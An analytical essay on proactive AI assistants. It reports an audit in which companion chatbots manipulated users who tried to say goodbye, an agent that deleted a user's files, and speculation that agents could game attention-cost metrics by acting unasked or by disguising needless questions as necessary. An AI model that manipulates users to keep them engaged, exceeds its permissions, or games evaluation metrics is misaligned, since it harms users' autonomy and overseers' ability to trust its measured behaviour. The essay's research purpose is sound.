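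The researchers had a language model play the user in six popular apps. The model exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then wrote something like "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies per app and identified the ones that tried to manipulate the user into staying. Manipulative replies made up 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai. Flourish, a wellness companion, produced none.

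De Freitas and colleagues point out that the first five apps earn more from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising when people use them more. Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a social purpose, and sold no premium extras. The comparison is suggestive, but Flourish is only one app. Among the other five, the type of revenue doesn't predict the rate very well. Chai carried advertising but had the lowest rate of the five, less than half that of Replika, which had no advertising.

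The audit also can't show that any company trained its chatbots to do this. In three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters. A chatbot playing a jealous boyfriend may beg the user to stay because jealous boyfriends in fiction do, even if no one trained it to increase engagement. But a company that noticed the begging increased use would have less reason to correct it.

To measure the effects, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The software randomly chose between a neutral reply and one of five manipulative ones taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies in an exchange with an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. (The neutral reply was slightly cooler in the second experiment.)

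| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages sent | Intention to leave the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All six manipulative replies kept people in the app longer. Three also significantly increased people's intention to leave the app for good, so a company that used them might lose customers. But the most effective reply, which hinted at something left unsaid, did not significantly change that intention. A company that tested all six to increase time in the app, with intention to leave as its guardrail metric, would choose that reply.

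The researchers attribute the extra messages to curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. They read 250 of the conversations that had continued past the goodbye, and in 75% of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. In 43%, the person answered politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot. This is a problem for a rule like Meta's, which stops the follow-ups only when a user doesn't answer, because a polite "I'm fine, thanks" presumably counts as an answer.

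The participants were paid and had only just started using the chatbot, and their intention to leave an imaginary app may not match what they would do with a real one. In a further experiment, which tested only the most effective reply, that reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to need a long relationship. An assistant could easily use the same tactic in a notification, such as "I found something odd about your flight", without saying what it found.

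### What each way of earning money rewards

A company gains from an unprompted action if the revenue it brings exceeds the cost of the computing. Imagine an assistant that could do one of three things for a user:

- It could start a chat about a film, which would occupy the user for ten minutes and use 2 cents of computing.
- It could find a cheaper internet contract, which would take up almost none of the user's time but use 40 cents of computing.
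- It could suggest a $200 pair of headphones, which would take two minutes of the user's time and 5 cents of computing, with a 5% chance of a sale.

Suppose advertising earns half a cent for each minute of use, and a company that bills by usage charges twice its computing costs. A commission is 3% of the price, and the internet provider pays no commission. Only the cheaper contract raises a subscriber's chance of renewing, by one percentage point, and a renewal is worth $100 to the company. The table shows the company's gain or loss in cents.

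| Source of revenue | Film chat | Cheaper internet | Headphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | +3 | −40 | −4 |
| Flat subscription | −2 | +60 | −5 |
| Usage billing | +2 | +40 | +5 |
| Commission on purchases | −2 | −40 | +25 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from how each company is paid. A company that sells advertising earns more from frequent contact that leads to long conversations. It has little reason to finish a job in the background, because nobody sees an ad while that happens. Of the companion apps in the audit, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried ads.

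A company that charges a flat subscription benefits from whatever makes people renew. In the example, that is the most useful action, and OpenAI makes the same argument when it says its goals are aligned with its users'. The match between usefulness and renewals is imperfect because people may also renew out of habit or attachment. A company might also find that a few reminders just before the renewal date produce as many renewals as a month of real help.

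Usage billing rewards a provider for work that uses a lot of computing, whether or not the work was worth doing. This matters more when the assistant starts the work itself, because the customer hasn't decided that the job is worth the price. A customer who sees a large charge for unrequested research will probably turn the feature off, which limits the problem. OpenAI bills software developers for use, but it sells Dots to consumers as part of a subscription.

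A company that earns commission has a reason to make its assistant suggest purchases, and it can lose money when the assistant gives honest advice. In OpenAI's example of the discounted TV, the dot claims back $300 for its user. A company that had earned a 3% commission on the original sale could lose $9 as a result. Meta and OpenAI have both built ways to pay through their assistants. Muse can check out with Link, a payment service from Stripe, and OpenAI's Wallet lets people approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). Meta's announcement doesn't mention a commission.

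Real companies mix these models. Muse is free for most of what people need, with subscriptions for those who want more, and Meta says it doesn't share conversations with its advertising systems. That weakens the usual explanation of how a free Meta product earns money, but Meta still has an interest in getting people to use Muse often enough to want a paid plan. None of this shows how either company trains its assistant. A company can have an incentive for years without acting on it, as Duolingo did when it refused to add reminders.

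### When extra use loses money

Sending one more notification costs a social network almost nothing, but an assistant that reads someone's email, compares prices and fills in forms uses much more computing power. Under a flat fee, the company can't charge extra for it.

SpaceX ran into this problem with Grok Bot, an always-on assistant it introduced in August 2026. By early November it had 800,000 paid weekly users (Osmonbekov, *Grok Bot is growing fast*, 2026). Elon Musk told a customer who had reached the weekly limit sooner than usual that the cost of serving users was "unsustainably high relative to revenue". The company seems to have tightened that limit (Wright, *Elon Musk Needs to Save Money on Grok*, 2026). In the same week, Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, described Dots as "on the compute heavy side" (Forlini, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*,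 2026).

OpenAI's subscribers can talk to their dots without using up their ordinary ChatGPT allowance, so a dot that starts long conversations adds to OpenAI's costs without bringing in an extra fee. This is a reason to expect an assistant with a flat price to limit the conversations it starts. Similarly, at Instagram, a budget meant to save computing also cut the number of notifications.

This restraint may not last, because computing keeps getting cheaper. OpenAI began sending easier tasks to smaller models in November, and it says that GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks. If a dot's background work cost $1 a day, or $30 a month, OpenAI would lose money on a $20 subscription. At one-seventh of that cost, the work would come to about $4.30 a month. In December OpenAI cited such savings when it extended Dots from its $100 plan to its $20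 plan. The same savings would let a company run more background checks for each user, giving the assistant more chances to find a reason to message them.

Cost also limits some kinds of contact more than others. Comparing internet contracts is expensive, but asking "How is the trip planning going?" takes one short message. A company that needed to save money could cut the research and keep sending the short messages. Its users would then be interrupted as often as before but get less information.

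### How assistants differ from notifications

Twitter's filter could only send a notification or withhold it. An assistant can also do a job without mentioning it, do it and report afterwards, or prepare it and ask for approval. Counting messages is a poor way to judge an assistant, because one that never asks permission will interrupt less. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an agent running on OpenClaw access to her email, and it deleted files from her Mac, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Asking her first would have added an interruption, but presumably one she would have wanted.

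Assistants can also make mistakes that are harder to undo. People can swipe away a useless notification, but undoing an unwanted booking may take hours. Dots and Muse reduce this risk by asking before sensitive actions. Most users have good reason to accept these interruptions, but if there are too many, people may start approving the requests without reading them.

An assistant with access to someone's calendar and email also has far more information about them than a platform that records only visits and clicks. It can hold back a message during a meeting or cancel a reminder about a bill the user has already paid. The same information would make pressure on users more effective. Pinterest used past activity to estimate who was most likely to come back if notified, whereas an assistant could also use what a person had confided about being lonely or short of money. Axios' *With new app,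 ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) reports that some users already found ChatGPT's memory of past chats intrusive when Pulse appeared.

Duolingo's staff could check every reminder in advance, but no company could check everything an assistant writes before it is sent. An assistant trained only on whether people replied would be rewarded for sending something every time, as Twitter's short-sighted policy was. It could also learn on its own that unfinished hints get more replies than complete answers.

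The most hopeful difference from social networks is that people can tell an assistant what they want. When Pulse launched, Platformer asked how often people would want a language model to contact them first. An assistant can ask its users this directly, while a social network has to infer the answer from clicks and opt-outs. According to OpenAI, college students who tried Pulse before its release often found it useful only after they told it what they wanted to see. A request such as "tell me about bills, but never suggest things to buy" is also much more precise than a switch that turns off every notification.

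If a user says "only contact me when it matters", one version of an assistant might write twice a month and another twice a week, and both could plausibly be following the instruction. A numerical limit, such as three messages a week, would leave less room for interpretation. Without one, a company that compared the two versions in an A/B test and judged them by return visits would probably choose the one that wrote twice a week.

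## Charging AI agents for the attention they use

A limit such as three messages a week controls how often an assistant contacts someone, but not whether the messages are useful. Researchers have been developing a method that also accounts for usefulness by subtracting the estimated burden of each interruption from the value of the help. An assistant therefore scores worse for sending a message its user didn't need.

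The idea is much older than chatbots. In 1999 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who later helped run the experiment in which office workers turned off their email alerts, argued that software should act unasked only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. In a simple version, let *p* be the probability that the user wants the help, *b* its benefit if they do, and *c* the cost of the interruption, which the user pays either way. The software should speak up when

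*pb* > *c*.

Suppose an assistant could offer to add a meeting proposed in an email to the user's calendar. The offer saves the user 120 seconds if they want it and takes 20 seconds to deal with. The assistant should make the offer if the chance that the user wants it is above one in six. If the user is concentrating and the interruption would take a minute of their time instead of 20 seconds, the chance has to be above one in two.

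Twitter's policy also used a threshold, but in Horvitz's rule both the benefit and the cost are the user's.

### A price for each question

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) penalized AI agents for asking questions during a task. They tested eight language models in four customer-service domains: a retailer, an airline, a telecoms company and an online shop where the agent bought things for a shopper. Another language model played the customer, who began with a vague request and gave details only when asked. Each agent earned a task reward between 0 and 1, based, for example, on how well a purchase matched what the shopper wanted.

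The study charges only for optional requests, such as clarifications, confirmations and suggestions that need a reply. Identity checks and other exchanges that company policy requires are free. The attention cost *A* of a session is the sum, over all optional questions, of

1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10).

Here *r* is how easy the question is to read and answer, from 0 to 20, and *v* is how useful the answer is likely to be, from 0 to 10. A language model judge gives both scores. A question gets a high *v* only if its answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it, and the user can supply it. Each question carries a charge of between one and three units.

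The two questions below and their scores are invented:

| Question | *r* | *v* | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your jacket is sold out in medium. Would you take a large, or a medium in grey?" | 16 | 8 | 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 |
| "Is this about Monday's order?" (The customer has only one order.) | 18 | 1 | 1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2.0 |

The second question is easier to answer but costs more, because the agent could have checked for itself.

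The utility of a session is

*U* = *R* − *λA*,

where *R* is the task reward and *λ* is how much reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of attention cost. If *λ* is 0.03, the question about the jacket is worth asking only if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.042, or 4.2 points on a scale of 100. The question about Monday's order would have to add 6 points, and it probably adds none.

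Two annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions to test whether the cost matched human impressions. When they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher cost more tiring 75% of the time. The usefulness score alone predicted their choice almost as well, at 73.6%, while reading difficulty alone did little better than chance. Pointless questions seem to be what tires people, or at least people reading a transcript. The researchers had chosen pairs whose costs differed by at least half a unit, so the measure may be less reliable for closer cases.

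### Limits of one, two or three questions

Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 optional questions per session. Zhang and colleagues then capped these at one, two or three, a limit they call an interruption budget. The table shows task reward on a scale of 100, and the utility left after subtracting 1, 3 or 10 points for each unit of attention cost. The utilities are calculated from the study's averages, and the best value in each column is in bold.

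| Questions allowed | Attention cost | Task reward | Utility at 1 point per unit | Utility at 3 points | Utility at 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 35.4 | **35.4** |
| 1 | 1.19 | 42.3 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 30.4 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 45.4 | 43.3 | **39.0** | 24.1 |
| 3 | 2.84 | 46.6 | 43.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| No limit | 4.42 | 49.4 | **45.0** | 36.1 | 5.2 |

Budgets of one to three questions cut the attention agents used by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task reward. The second range overstates their benefit, because agents that asked no questions already scored 35.4 points. Asking without a limit added 14 points, and budgets of one, two and three questions kept 49%, 71% and 80% of that gain.

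The savings also depend on what counts as an interruption. Customers also had to answer more than three required requests from agents per session. If each of these also counts as one unit, the budgets save only 17% to 38%.

Telling the agents to ask sparingly cut attention cost by only 16%. The researchers also tried a method closer to Horvitz's rule, in which the model estimates how much each question would reduce its uncertainty about what the user needs, and asks only if the estimate is high enough. With this method, attention cost rose by 4% and reward fell by two points. In the three models the researchers checked, the estimates for approved questions did not correlate with the judge's usefulness scores. The researchers had adapted the method from other work and say the result applies only to their version. Still, a rule that compares benefit with attention cost can't work if the estimates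 of benefit are wrong.

In the online shop, a limit of three questions raised attention cost by 10%, apparently because mentioning the limit encouraged agents to ask. But asking too little was a bigger problem in this domain than asking too much. Shoppers had an average of seven unstated requirements, and even agents with no limit discovered only 31% of them.

The number of questions a model asks is also a poor measure of how well it asks them. In the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and scored 5.5 points higher than when it asked none, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. A single limit for every assistant would therefore restrict the ones whose questions are most worth answering.

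### Checking a question before asking it

An agent with a budget still has to choose which questions to ask. Zhang and colleagues added a review step in which the same model checks each proposed question against a memory of the user's exact replies and what the agent has already looked up. The model can approve the question, replace it with a better one or block it.

Under the same budgets, review with the memory reduced attention cost by a further 13% and lowered reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions that the judge had scored 4 or below for usefulness, but only 5% of those scored 8 or above. Review without the memory removed good and bad questions about equally.

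The review also blocked some questions it should have allowed. A product page may list every waist size without showing which one the shopper wears. The reviewing model often treated such options as the shopper's preferences, and 27% of shopping sessions included no questions, compared with 11% without review. When the researchers required a specific reason for each block, reward in the shop rose by 5.2 points for the three models they tested.

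Reviewing adds an average of 1.8 model calls and about eight seconds of computing per session. The provider pays for that computing and the user gets most of the benefit, so a company that looks only at usage has little reason to add reviewing.

### How other tests score needless interruptions

Several other tests of AI agents published in 2026 penalize unwanted contact, but they don't charge the agent for the user's attention.

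*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 500 hours of computer activity from real people, mostly students. A model has to predict the moments when the person turned to an AI tool. Precision is the share of the model's interruptions that came at one of those moments, so a needless interruption lowers it. Recall is the share of those moments that the model caught. The labels come from the activity log, so no person or model judges whether an interruption was welcome.

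GPT-4o-mini, with a simple prompt, had a recall of 96.2% and a precision of 52.7%. These figures and its accuracy imply that it would have interrupted at about 86% of the moments when the person had not turned to AI. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 68.1%. Because the two kinds of moment were about equally common in the test, a program that always interrupted would have scored 66.7%, and one that never interrupted would have scored zero. F1 penalizes needless interruptions, but too weakly to put a program that always interrupts far behind.

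Tang and colleagues raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 57.3% to 74.0% by training it on real activity. But the labels are an imperfect guide to what people want. People who open a chatbot when they need it may still dislike being offered help, and others may welcome help they hadn't thought to ask for.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, trained a small model to decide when a larger one should make a suggestion. False alarms lower the small model's score too, and here a model trained to predict people's reactions judges the suggestions. With one open model, the small model raised precision from 15% to 57% while recall fell only from 99% to 97%. However, the paper aims to reduce computing. Each decision takes about 11 milliseconds, so an assistant could check almost continuously for opportunities to interrupt.

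*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) tests whether an assistant remembers how a person likes to be helped, including how often it should make contact unprompted. Four simulated users, based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, react to the assistant over 99 sessions covering four months. Unwanted contact and too little contact both count as mismatches with the user's preference. Software checks whether the assistant chose the right setting, while a language model and the simulated user rate how it behaved.

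Assistants without memory chose the right setting 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random choice. Three memory systems that search past conversations did no better than no memory. A simpler system, which keeps a summary file and reads all of it each time, reached 59.2%. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder. All the systems had stored the objection, but the three that search failed to retrieve it, and the assistant chose frequent contact again.

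This weakens one of the main advantages an assistant has over a notification system, that users can tell it what they want. When Li and colleagues gave the models the correct preference directly, the models chose the right setting nearly every time, so the main problem was getting the preference to the model when it needed it.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym, a set of ten simulated situations that each last 7 to 10 days. It has no separate penalty for interruptions. Agents earn credit for doing nothing when no help is needed, for putting off work that can wait, and for acting as independently as the user wants. Fixed rules and two language models score the agents. On average, agents gave immediate attention to the right task 44% of the time, but explicitly put off the competing one only 11% of the time.

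The language models scored trust leniently, giving Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.25 out of 5 although it acted with the level of independence the user wanted only about half the time. When 30 people read similar scenarios, their trust fell by an average of 1.86 points after an agent went against the user's wishes, even though it had done the task correctly. When the agent followed the user's wishes again, trust rose by only 1.27 points. If language models also underestimate how much an interruption bothers people, a charge for attention based on their scores will be too low.

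The participants also cared about timing. Only 27% accepted correct help that competed with what they were doing, but 98% accepted help prepared overnight, even if it would need correcting in the morning.

### From questions to unprompted messages

The interruption-budget study comes closest to Horvitz's rule, but its formula doesn't transfer directly to an assistant that starts conversations, because the customers in the study had already asked for something and were waiting for it. Without a limit, 19% of the agents' optional requests were suggestions, the kind most like an unprompted message. With a limit of one question, 94% of the optional requests were clarifications.

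A question's usefulness score depends on whether the current task needs the answer, but a message about a rising internet bill may not relate to any current task. To score that message, the judge would need to estimate what the user would lose if the assistant stayed silent, allowing for the chance that they would have noticed the increase anyway. This estimate resembles uplift, except that it measures the user's benefit instead of an extra visit.

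The formula also has no term for what the user is doing. It assigns a question the same 1.4 units whether the user is waiting for a reply or in the middle of a meeting. That may be acceptable in a customer-service chat, but it would be a serious omission for phone notifications.

An agent can also avoid the charge by acting without asking. If it guesses correctly, it may earn as high a task reward as if it had asked, but people in Oh and colleagues' study lost trust in agents that acted without asking. The budget study gives users some protection by not charging agents for confirmations that company policy requires. A personal assistant may have no such policy unless its user writes one.

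These weaknesses would matter more if a company used the formula to train an agent. Zhang and colleagues used it only to evaluate existing agents. Even so, the share of messages with several questions rose from 52.5% without a limit to 64.1% with a limit of one. Training could encourage more of this bundling, or teach an agent to phrase needless questions so they seem necessary to the judge.

Another limitation is that the results depend on the simulated customer's instructions. With GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, reviewing questions against memory raised the task reward by 11.7 points when the customer revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points under the benchmark's original customer instructions. Nobody knows which version behaves more like real customers.

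### Who sets the price of attention

The table of budgets shows how much the best budget depends on *λ*, even with the same agents and questions. If a unit of attention is worth one point of reward, the best policy is to let agents ask as much as they like. At three points, the best budget is two questions, and at ten it is zero.

Zhang and colleagues chose 0.03 as an illustration after running their evaluation, and they report reward and cost separately so that readers can apply their own value. They also note that *λ* differs between users. It probably varies with the situation for a single user too, since a parent might want no questions at dinner but gladly answer ten while planning a holiday.

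A provider that chooses *λ* could set it so low that its assistant interrupts users almost as often as if *λ* were zero, and still say truthfully that the assistant takes their attention into account. Douyin's operators can already adjust a similar weight on annoyance, and a company that earns more from frequent contact has a reason to choose a small one. Users couldn't easily tell, because *λ* is a number inside the software and its effect depends on how the company measures benefit. A cap on messages is cruder, but users can check it by counting the messages they receive.

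A company could also keep *λ* the same and change *R*. If it counted a reply or a return visit as part of the value of helping, the formula would look unchanged but would again reward engagement.

### Testing the price against what people want

The human evidence for the attention penalty comes from a few professional annotators who read finished conversations, and none of them was interrupted while doing something else. A stronger test would have people use real assistants for several months and randomly vary how much weight each assistant gives to its user's attention.

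Researchers could then ask users about a random sample of messages, including some the assistant decided not to send. If they asked only about sent messages, an assistant that rarely makes contact could get an excellent score while failing to mention things its user wanted to know. If the measure works, people should usually say they wanted the messages with positive utility and did not want the others. The measure should also distinguish between two people who open the same messages but feel differently about being interrupted.

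To estimate *λ*, researchers would need people to make real trade-offs. Participants could try several levels of contact, see what each one helped them with or caused them to miss, and then choose one. Trying them first matters because the participants in Fitz and colleagues' batching experiment didn't seem to notice which schedule had helped them. Researchers should also start people at different levels. If those who start with two messages a week and those who start with twenty choose similar numbers, their choices probably reflect what they want, but if most people keep their starting level, their choices mainly reflect the default.

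The scores used to charge an agent for attention should also predict effects that people don't report directly, such as how long they take to return to their work and how stressed they feel that evening. If the scores match annotators' judgments but don't predict these effects, they measure how annoying a conversation looks to someone reading it later.
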